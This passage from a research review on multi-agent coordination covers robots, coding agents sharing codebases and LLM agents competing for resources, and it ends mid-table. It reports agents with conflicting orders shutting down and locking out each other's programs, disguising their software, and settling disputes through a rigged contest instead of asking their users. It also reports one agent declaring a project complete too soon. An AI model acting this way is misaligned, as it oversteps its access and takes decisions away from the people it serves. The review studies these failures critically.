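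For comparison, the researchers trained a joint learner to maximise the agents' combined reward. This learner had the advantage of knowing the other agents' tasks. The researchers trained both methods with ten random seeds and ran 3,000 test episodes.

In the kitchen with one other agent, the blended policies completed more recipes than the joint learner, both for the robot and for the group. The robot also finished its own recipe almost as often as a robot that ignored the other agent. The joint learner found ways to help itself or the other agent, but not both. In navigation, the two methods performed almost equally. The researchers think the kitchen was harder for the joint learner because rewards there come late and it is hard to tell whose action earned them.

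Knowing the others' goals made only a small difference. In the kitchen, a robot that knew the others' recipes did slightly but significantly better than one that had to infer them. In navigation, the difference was negligible. The network's estimates of these goals were least accurate at the start of an episode and improved until about 60 percent of the way through, so the robot probably missed some early chances to help.

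Separate training saves work when there are many combinations of tasks. The robot's side of the kitchen had three recipes and the other side had four, so a robot working with three others could face 3 × 4³ = 192 combinations. A joint learner has to train on the combinations it will meet, but the blended policies need no retraining for a new one. They still outperformed the joint learner with four agents in the kitchen and five in the navigation test. They did worse in a foraging game where everyone had the same goal, which Rother and colleagues attribute to the extra randomness in the blended policies slowing the robot down.

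The experiments show that a robot can help others without giving up much of its own reward, but they provide less evidence about avoiding interference. Rother and colleagues separated the two sides of the kitchen to rule out collisions, so the robot could not stand in the cook's way.

The method also assumes that the robot can observe everything, chooses from a fixed set of actions, and can do by itself any task it is meant to support. A sandwich robot that can't cook stew can't estimate how much it is hindering someone who is making stew. The other agents in the experiments were trained policies, not people. *Implicitly Cooperative Agents through Impact-Aware Learning*, Rother's earlier outline of his doctoral research, describes a plan to ask people how satisfied they are with such robots, in a simulator and in a real demonstration.

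### Side effects that no robot causes alone

A robot that considers its own impact can still contribute to harm that arises only when several robots act together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of warehouse robots carrying large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor causes no trouble, but several at once block the corridor for human workers.

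In this method, a central monitor calculates a penalty for the whole group and divides it among the robots. Each robot's share depends on how much it could have reduced the penalty by itself, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur the maximum penalty of 10. One could have reduced it to 4, and the other couldn't have reduced it at all. The formula adds each robot's possible reduction to the maximum penalty, which gives 16 and 10, and divides the penalty in that proportion, so the shares are about 6.2 and 3.8. Each robot then plans its own route, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

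Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this with two real robots on a map where the robots couldn't completely avoid side effects. The table shows how much of the time the robots were in situations that caused a side effect.

| Method | Time in such situations |
|---|---|
| No correction | 40% |
| Difference reward | 39% |
| Considerate reward, adapted from Alamdari and colleagues | 47% |
| Blame assignment | 10% |

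The difference reward also estimates each robot's contribution, but with a simpler formula. The considerate reward did worse than no correction. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that each robot became less cautious because it received only a reduced penalty. Alamdari and colleagues designed the considerate reward for one learning robot among others with fixed behaviour, so the result doesn't show that it fails in that setting.

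The robots don't need models of each other to use blame assignment. The monitor needs information about which combinations of actions do harm, and a way to calculate what would have happened if a robot had acted differently. As with traffic laws on a grid, someone else holds the knowledge that each robot would otherwise need about the others. This is feasible in a warehouse with one operator, but probably not in a kitchen where the robots belong to different people.

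### Others who take advantage

In the experiments by Alamdari, Yang, Rother and their colleagues, the considerate robot learns while the other agents follow policies that don't adapt to it, so they can't learn to exploit its consideration. Earlier cases suggest that people and machines might. Automated cars cut in when they predict that other drivers will brake, and an agent that never gives way does well in a simulated crowd that always gives way.

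The owner in the garden example could exploit a considerate robot by exaggerating the loss. If the owner convinces the robot that each walk through the garden loses the owner 200 points instead of 20, a coefficient of 1 is enough to make the robot build the fence. Exaggerating the loss tenfold has the same effect as having the robot give it ten times the weight. A robot that learns people's rewards from what they say or do would need some protection against this.

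Two very considerate robots can also interfere with each other. In the workshop, a robot with a coefficient above 1 prefers to let the other use the key first. If both robots had such a coefficient, each would wait for the other.

Rother and colleagues' weighting limits how much a robot gives up for others, because a robot that is certain of its next step carries on with it. But the entropy of the robot's task policy is high whether its actions are all equally good or all equally useless. If a cook blocks the only way to the bread, the task policy may rate all the robot's remaining actions the same. The robot then follows its interaction policy and starts helping the cook who is blocking it.

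## Coding agents working on one codebase

When one language-model agent interferes with another's coding work, the damage stays in the files, whereas a robot blocking a dish rack stops being a problem once it moves away. Several agents often work at once on the same codebase, the files that make up a program, usually each on its own copy. A merge combines changes from separate copies into one version, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main version. A lock marks a file or task as reserved for one agent.

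An agent can overwrite a file that another has just written. It can also build on an outdated version, for example by calling a function that another agent has since renamed. Two agents can also make changes that work separately but fail together. Git, the standard program for merging code, reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines, but it doesn't check whether changes to different lines work together.

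Agents often work at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 79.4 percent of which were open at the same time as another agent's. In its own trial merges, 167 of 716 pairs changed the same lines in conflicting ways, but the sample was not representative, so the rate elsewhere may differ considerably.

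### Choosing tasks or receiving them

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when somebody else divides the work. Teams of one to five agents wrote a mathematics library, a program for analysing sales data or a program for drawing graphics, each consisting of 20 functions. All the agents in a team used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). In some teams a program assigned the functions in advance, while in others the agents chose their own and could discuss the choice.

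The self-organising teams had three kinds of conflict:

- Two agents edited the same file at the same time, and one silently overwrote the other's work.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round.
- An agent tried to write a function before a teammate had finished another function that it depended on.

In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same function in the first round. The function was supposed to round numbers for a drawing, and one agent planned to round to two decimal places while another planned on three.

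Self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, while teams with assigned work were 1.36 times as fast as a single agent.

Even perfect coordination can't make a team faster than the tasks allow. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *n* agents can be at most

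1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. For five agents, it is about 3.6 if 90 percent of the work can proceed in parallel, and about 1.2 if only 20 percent can.

Assigning work in advance also made agents wait longer for the slowest one, because no other agent could take over its tasks. The median difference between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds per round with assigned work and 1.42 seconds without.

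The agents with assigned work rarely needed to know what their teammates were doing, because the researchers had already decided how the pieces would fit together. The researchers had put each function in its own file, specified its name, inputs and expected behaviour, and listed which functions depended on which. The program gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

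Giving each agent separate files prevents overwriting, but the code in one file often relies on code in another. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes the service faster by keeping a copy of each price it has looked up. The agent also changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works on its own, and git merges them without a conflict. But if the service has looked up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns the saved 100.

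The first agent introduced a rule that every price update must delete the stored copy. The second agent didn't know about this rule and wrote a bulk update that broke it. A test would catch the error only if it looked up a price, ran the bulk update and looked up the price again. Neither agent had a reason to write such a test, because neither knew about both changes.

Xia and colleagues measured this kind of interference by running the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the two changes together. They counted a failure of the combined changes only if the test passed with each change alone. They first used 417 pairs of related improvements that people had made to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Agents made the two improvements in each pair separately, and only one of 834 runs showed interference.

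The researchers then created tasks in which conflicts were likely. A script changed one of 12 existing Django functions by renaming it, requiring an extra input or changing the kind of result it returned. An agent that couldn't see the change wrote new code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, although the two changes usually touched different lines. When the agent received a short message describing the change, the failure occurred in only 19 of 108 runs.

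Neither rate shows how common these conflicts are in ordinary work. The researchers designed the constructed tasks to cause them, while the developers who wrote the Django improvements had probably already made their changes compatible during review. The researchers also left out pairs whose original changes conflicted line by line. The message was complete and accurate because it described a finished change, but an agent still working may not know exactly what it will change.

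The researchers had at first found much more interference in the Django pairs, because they ran fewer tests on each change alone than on the combined version. A mistake by one agent could therefore look like a conflict between the two. Researchers who test only the merged code can make the same error.

### Eighty agents building a game

The projects in these experiments were small, and the researchers knew in advance what the finished code should do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more open-ended task. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a code repository and a forum. Anthropic ran the experiment with five of its models.

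It measured the fraction of pull requests the agents merged and their code sharing, meaning how much they worked on each other's files. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's score across all files is an average that gives more weight to files where it wrote more of the code. If an agent wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another of the same length, other agents wrote the remaining 10 and 90 percent, and its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never edits a shared file scores 0.

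| Models | Pull requests | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly unmerged in large groups | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly merged | Agents kept largely to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Mostly merged | Agents worked on each other's files relatively often |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. Agents often abandoned a pull request once it conflicted with another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided such conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

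A high merge rate can therefore result from good coordination or from agents working separately. It is also a poor measure of the product's quality. All the groups made bad games, which had confusing interfaces and steep learning curves and ran at speeds unsuitable for people.

### Why naming a chief made little difference

Anthropic also varied the instructions. The basic version told agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. These differences had little effect, which seems to contradict the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, where assigning work helped a lot.

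The most likely explanation is that assigning roles or a chief doesn't by itself divide the task workably. Mieczkowski and colleagues had already divided the project into functions and settled how those functions would connect. Telling ten agents to do "core programming" leaves them to work out who will write the combat system and what information it will exchange with the map. A chief would have to make these decisions while the game kept changing. The two experiments also differed in group size, measures and kind of project, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

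Experience at Cursor, which makes a code editor, supports this explanation. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system in which hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Planner agents studied the project and created specific tasks, which worker agents carried out. This division of roles solved most of the coordination problems Cursor had when all its agents had equal status.

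The system also enforced the division of labour. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, planners in the final version wrote no code but could hand part of their area to another planner, which then had full responsibility for it. Workers did not communicate with each other and knew nothing about the wider system. Each worked on its own copy of the code and sent a single report, including any concerns or unexpected findings, to the planner that had requested the task.

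An earlier version had one agent that planned, assigned tasks, wrote code, merged changes and decided when the work was finished. It sometimes did the work itself, refused to create more than a few tasks or declared the project complete too soon. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles. The chiefs in the game experiment may have had a similar problem, although Anthropic doesn't report how they spent their time.

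The software developer Willison quotes Lin as saying that most commits, or saved sets of changes, had no merge conflicts because the system divided the tasks well. The planners decided where the workers' tasks would meet, so the workers could manage without models of each other. This account comes from the system's developer and includes no controlled comparison. Cursor also did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws.

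### Locks and what they cost

When nobody assigns the work, agents can reserve tasks for themselves. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by creating a lock file, a text file named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its lock file.

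No agent directed the others, and they had no other way to communicate. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. In about 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

The locks worked well while there were many separate errors to fix. But when the agents started compiling the kernel, they all hit the same error, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Reserving tasks didn't help because there was in effect only one task, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

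Carlini solved this by changing how the agents tested their work. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel, and the new compiler compiled only a random selection of files. If the kernel failed to run, the error had to involve those files. Agents could then find and work on different errors in parallel. Some errors appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents later had to test for those as well.

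Cursor had much more trouble with locks. In its first design, 20 agents of equal status recorded their tasks in one shared file, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. The agents spent most of their time waiting, and together they achieved about as much as two or three agents would have without the delays.

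Locks like these are a convention, because they protect the file only if every agent checks for them. Social laws for robots on a grid likewise depend on every robot obeying them. Software can enforce the locks, as git did for the compiler team. File ownership can also be a convention. In the game experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly stayed out of each other's files, although the basic instructions only told them to form teams.

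Cursor next let agents read the shared file freely. An agent could save a change only if no other agent had changed the file since it last read it, and otherwise had to try again. This resembles backing off after a collision, except that the agent may first have to reconsider its change in light of what the other wrote. The new method was more reliable than locks, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. As with the newer models in the game experiment, there were few conflicts partly because there was work the agents did not attempt together.

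Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested a different kind of shared record. Agents recorded their claims on tasks in a log stored in git, and every copy of the log eventually contained the same entries. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78 percent to zero, and useful output more than tripled. A simpler tracker based on an ordinary file lost some entries when agents wrote to it at the same time. Reliable claims can prevent agents from doing the same task twice, but other agents can't learn from a claim how the finished code will behave.

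### Testing every change

Automatic tests can catch some of the conflicts that locks miss. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini set up continuous integration, which tests each change an agent submits, and made the rules stricter so that agents could not add code that broke existing features.

Strict testing can also create interference. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system. Many agents then left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin suggested keeping a separate version for release, where an agent regularly fixes the remaining errors.

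Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, because hundreds of them had to wait for it. Like the remote workers who answered requests from robotaxis, a central checker can become a bottleneck when many agents need it at once.

### What agents wrongly assume about a partner

Agents could in principle avoid many conflicts by telling each other what they plan to do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 pairs of programming tasks. Two agents each added a different feature to the same program, working on separate copies. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built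 both features.

Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but did not significantly improve any model's success rate. Agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

The researchers examined 50 failed attempts to find out why coordination broke down.

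| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent had described its work, but its partner acted as if the work wasn't happening |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents failed to share information or answer questions |

In the most common kind of failure, an agent had information about its partner but did not use it. For example, one agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner told it exactly where the function would be, but the first agent continued as if the function would not exist. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent can't check its partner's code when the two work on separate copies of the codebase.

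Later work shows that pairs don't have to do worse than single agents. *Relic* (2026) compared three arrangements on 47 of these tasks, all using Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent succeeded on 26 and an ordinary pair on 13. A pair in the Relic system, which organises agents as equals without a permanent leader, succeeded on 28. Since the model was the same, the difference came from how the work was organised.

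### When an agent must know what another is doing

The agents in CooperBench knew they had a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive requests from different people and may not know about each other. For example, one developer might ask for a list to be sorted in a way that ignores capitalization, while another asks for the same list in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and neither version includes both changes.

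The researchers used two kinds of task. In the first, both requests required changes to the same code, and simply merging two separate solutions didn't work. In the second, the agents wrote different pieces that had to fit together. One solution could always satisfy both requests. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks of the first kind and 35 of the second.

| Arrangement | Changes to the same code | Pieces that must fit together |
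|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

Telling the agents about each other's existence made no significant difference, and messages helped little. The agents did much better when each also received the other's request, but in that setup they were also told to solve both problems together, so having the request may not explain all of the improvement.

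When agents knew each other's requests, merge conflicts fell from 67 to 18 percent of runs, and 85 percent of the conversations about changes to the same code settled who would edit the disputed part. These conversations suggest that knowing each other's goals let the agents create an ownership rule for that task. In 15 percent of the conversations, however, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which would not work for a large group.

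Agents often read ordinary messages too late for them to be useful. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, but recipients read only 21 to 23 percent of messages before their own first edit and never read about a third. Letting agents test their own work didn't make up for the missing information. When agents working at the same time could run the tests for their own requests, they succeeded together in only 38 percent of the tasks that required changes to the same code. A single agent with both requests and all the tests succeeded in 98 percent.

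More information could also do harm, as Durfee had argued. When agents worked one after the other, the second could usually build on what it found in the files. But when it also saw the history of the first agent's edits, the share of handovers in which it overwrote them rose from 15 to 30 percent. Judging by their records, these agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as an existing feature and extended it.

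An agent may not need to know its partner's whole request if it knows exactly what will change in the code it depends on. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested this on an invoicing program. One agent replaced an amount in dollars with an amount in cents under a new name, while another wrote code to add up the amounts. Without coordination, the merged program failed in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, and it failed in all 15 when the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. When a planning program described the change exactly and merged the first agent's work before the second's, all 15 runs succeeded.

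The planner also gives agents separate files where it can. If two tasks need the same file, it schedules them at different times. In simulations with many agents changing one file at once, there were no conflicts with the planner. Warnings sent after an overlap had appeared were no better than no coordination, because the agents had already written the conflicting code.

The live experiment changed the timing, detail and order of work at the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The planner also relies on people to list the files each task will change and the code it will depend on. A team can do this for a planned change, such as a new invoice format, but it is harder when an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs to change something another agent is using.

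## Language-model agents with conflicting orders or a scarce resource

In most of the coding tasks so far, one program could satisfy every request, and the agents only had to find it. Sometimes no such program exists, as when one user wants a service written in Rust and another wants the same service in Go. In other cases, agents need the same limited resource, such as places in a job queue. Agents based on the same language model face an extra difficulty here, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time.

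### Three copies with incompatible orders

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of a model were told to rewrite the same Python program, each into a different language. Each copy worked from its own virtual computer, and the program was on a fourth that all three could change. Nobody told them about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

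With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the shared computer and disguised their own software. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All the agents but one refused to continue |
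| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others were following different orders. Many apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

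Agents can interfere with each other a lot before reaching a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out and only later restored their access.

This is goal competition in Mataric's sense. Taking turns wouldn't resolve it, just as it wouldn't for the robots that open and close the same door.

### Understanding the others or stopping to ask

Anthropic suspects that agents are helped to settle such conflicts by consistently considering what the others think and how they will react, and by having the judgment to stop and defer to a human when a situation is ambiguous. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because it compared whole models, which differ in many ways, and agents in successful truces often did both.

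Some details suggest that it helps agents to understand each other. Agents escalated when they mistook conflicting orders for hostility, and a correct idea of the others' goals removed the reason to fight. But sabotage also requires prediction, since an agent disguising a program has to anticipate what its rivals will look for. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program look like a rival's, and its ability to predict its rivals' behaviour made it more dangerous to them.

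Agents can also reach a truce without consulting the people who gave them their orders. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their programming languages. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. The losing agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent had considered the others carefully, and the fighting stopped, but the agents had settled a question that their users should have decided.

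A disposition to stop, such as the rule "if something undoes your work twice, stop and tell your user", requires no model of anyone. If all three agents had followed this rule, the conflict would have ended after a few overwrites and the users would have learned that their orders clashed. If only one had stopped, the other two would have carried on, though its report might still have alerted somebody. The rule also depends on a person answering soon, which didn't always happen when the robotaxis asked for help during the blackout.

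Agents often don't stop to ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a coding benchmark in which agents rarely asked for clarification of vague instructions and instead confidently went ahead. On this evidence, stopping probably limits the damage more than understanding the other agents does, though that understanding helps an agent recognise that it should stop and explain the problem to its user. To test this directly, researchers could tell some copies of a model about the other agents' orders, instruct other copies to stop and ask, and compare the damage.

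### Why similar agents collide

Copies of a model often make similar choices even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once in an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of them created a git branch (a separate line of changes) with the same name. In another experiment, a group of agents had to work together while each built something impressive. Although they could have divided up the possibilities by messaging each other, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

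An agent and its copies often pick the same option because it seems the most natural to all of them. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) cites a study by Ballestero and colleagues that paired 16 language models with copies of themselves in games that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. The copies still made the same choice 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

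Similarity helps agents when they benefit from making the same choice. In a pricing game where Anthropic's agents could not communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which benefited the sellers but not their customers.

When similar agents compete for limited capacity, they can bring the whole system to a halt. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often helps an agent only while the others don't do the same. Ethernet stations wait longer after each failed attempt, but these agents had no shared rule requiring that. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on a protocol, though it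 expects the result to depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

### Why tossing coins can beat clever reasoning

The El Farol problem is a simple model of competition for limited capacity. A bar is worth visiting only if few others go, and everyone has to decide at the same time. Suppose there are four agents and the bar has room for two.

If each of the four agents tosses a coin to decide whether to go to the bar, there are 16 equally likely results. No agents go in one result, one goes in four, two go in six, three go in four, and all four go in one. The bar is overcrowded when three or more go, which happens in 5 of the 16 results, or on 31 percent of nights. On average, (4 × 1 + 6 × 2)/16 = 1 agent a night has an enjoyable visit.

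Now suppose all four agents reason the same way from last night's attendance. The bar was empty, so each concludes there will be room, and all four go. The next night each concludes the bar will be full, and all stay home. The bar is overcrowded every other night and empty the rest, so nobody ever enjoys a visit.

The average attendance is two in both cases, but it varies more when agents think alike. If *N* agents each go with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance of attendance is

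*Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For the four agents, this is 1 if they toss separate coins and 4 if they always make the same choice. A rota would be better than either, because two agents could enjoy the bar every night, but all four would first have to agree on who goes when.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 runs in which three or four language-model agents decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. The agents saw how many had requested one in recent rounds. With four agents and two units, groups using larger models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, requested more than the two available units in 72.5 percent of rounds. Groups using smaller models did so in 53.8 percent, and agents deciding by coin toss would do so in 31.25 percent.

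The larger models' agents must have made too many requests overall, so Mori and Johnson's view that similar reasoning made the agents' requests rise and fall together can't be the whole explanation. Every overloaded round has at least three requests, so if the agents had averaged two requests per round, at most two thirds of rounds could have been overloaded. In groups of three with one unit to share, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89 percent of rounds, while agents told to be cautious did so in 25 percent. The comparison between large and small models is uncertain because the runs differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

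*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a shared prediction can do harm. Fifty agents using the same small GPT-5.4 model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip on a road chosen by *n* agents lasted 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. All the agents remembered their own recent trips and were told to consider how others might react. The researchers varied what else the agents learned each day.

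| Daily information | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, with a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 minutes |

If the agents chose roads by coin toss, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes. Without any daily information, almost all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowding moved from one road to the other. With the warning, about 96 percent of them stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave. At a split of 47 to 3, the trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have taken 26.4 minutes. The agents learned every day which road had been less crowded, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds the researchers observed.

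In groups of 20 agents, the warning cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65 when five agents received it, but raised it to 95 when all 20 did. Agents that didn't receive the warning saw the previous day's travel times. Claude and Gemini models also became more likely to avoid the recommended road after the warning, but they didn't settle on one road.

All-human groups stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

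A stronger language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chong and colleagues had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides and rewarded those on the less popular side. A single agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the other ten, which used the weaker Flash-Lite, but the difference was noisy. When six agents used the stronger model, they did worse than the other five. The researchers then gave each agent a private random number to help it act differently from its copies, but the agents rarely followed it. A designer who wants agents to choose at random should therefore have a program make the random choice.

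### When copies benefit from thinking alike

Agents that reason alike should do better when they only have to give the same answer. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) used this idea in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* to settle disputes between simulated robots. Two to six robots each had to reach a different goal on a grid 20 squares wide. A language model ranked the goals for each robot, and the robots exchanged their rankings once. If several robots picked the same goal, each robot's copy of the model named the robot that should have it. If all the copies named the same robot, that robot got the goal. Otherwise they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the program chose at random.

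Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. Under a fixed rule that the lowest-numbered robot wins, robot 1 gets G and robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If both copies instead name robot 2 as the winner, robot 2 reaches G in 4 steps and robot 1 reaches H in 5.

The seven models produced 8,511 conflicts. The table gives the average number of steps until the last robot arrived, under the fixed rule and when the copies named a winner.

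| Model | Agreement at the first attempt | Steps with the fixed rule | Steps with naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps. A greedy rule without any language model, which sends each robot to its nearest goal and breaks ties by number, took 16.11. Both Llama models did worse than this greedy rule even when the fixed rule settled every dispute, so disagreement was only part of the reason. Their original rankings of the goals must also have been poor.

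When agents have to choose different actions, naming a winner lets them coordinate by all giving the same answer. The prompts also told the agents that the others were identical models, so each could predict the others by working out its own answer. Predicting other agents this way takes very little work, but it may fail when robots use models from different companies, which the experiment didn't test. The copies also shared a reward, so none of them gained by naming its own robot. The three agents with conflicting orders had no such common interest, which is why the Rust agent looked for a contest it would win.

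Naming a winner was modestly better than using a fixed convention where the models ranked the goals well. With Gemma 4 12B, it saved an average of 0.28 steps.

### Telling agents to think about each other

If agents interfere with each other because each ignores the others, telling them to think about each other might help. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this in a guessing game. Ten agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many of them there were or what the others had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

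Agents that all adjust in the same way can miss the target forever. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 50, and each agent guesses 4, for a total of 40. If all ten raise their guesses by 2, the total becomes 60, and if all ten then lower them by 2, it returns to 40. If only five raise their guesses by 2, the total is 50.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third also told agents to consider what others might do. Groups with the third prompt developed more stable roles, in which agents' guesses complemented each other. But the three kinds of group didn't differ significantly in how often they found the target. A further analysis suggested that the instruction helped indirectly by making agents' behaviour more complementary, but this effect fell just short of statistical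 significance.

Other models gave mixed results. Three more capable models succeeded more often with personalities, with or without the instruction, than with the rules alone. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions. Agents using Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes deliberated endlessly, including about what the other agents were thinking.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found much larger effects, both good and bad. In their simplest task, two agents chose between A and B for 15 rounds and each earned 5 points whenever they chose differently. Every game started with both having made the same choice, and each agent saw only its partner's last move. The researchers fixed how deeply each agent reasoned:

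- An agent at depth 0 responds to its partner's last move as if the partner will repeat it, so after a clash it switches.
- An agent at depth 1 expects its partner to be at depth 0 and therefore to switch, so it stays.
- An agent at depth 2 expects its partner to be at depth 1 and therefore to stay, so it switches.

A pair succeeds only if one agent switches and the other stays. Mu and colleagues also tested the agents in a version of Overcooked and on a grid where they had to get past each other, using Llama 3.3 70B throughout. Pairs that failed were counted as taking the maximum time, 100 steps in Overcooked and 30 on the grid.

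| Depths of the two agents | Points in the choice game | Steps on the grid | Steps in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
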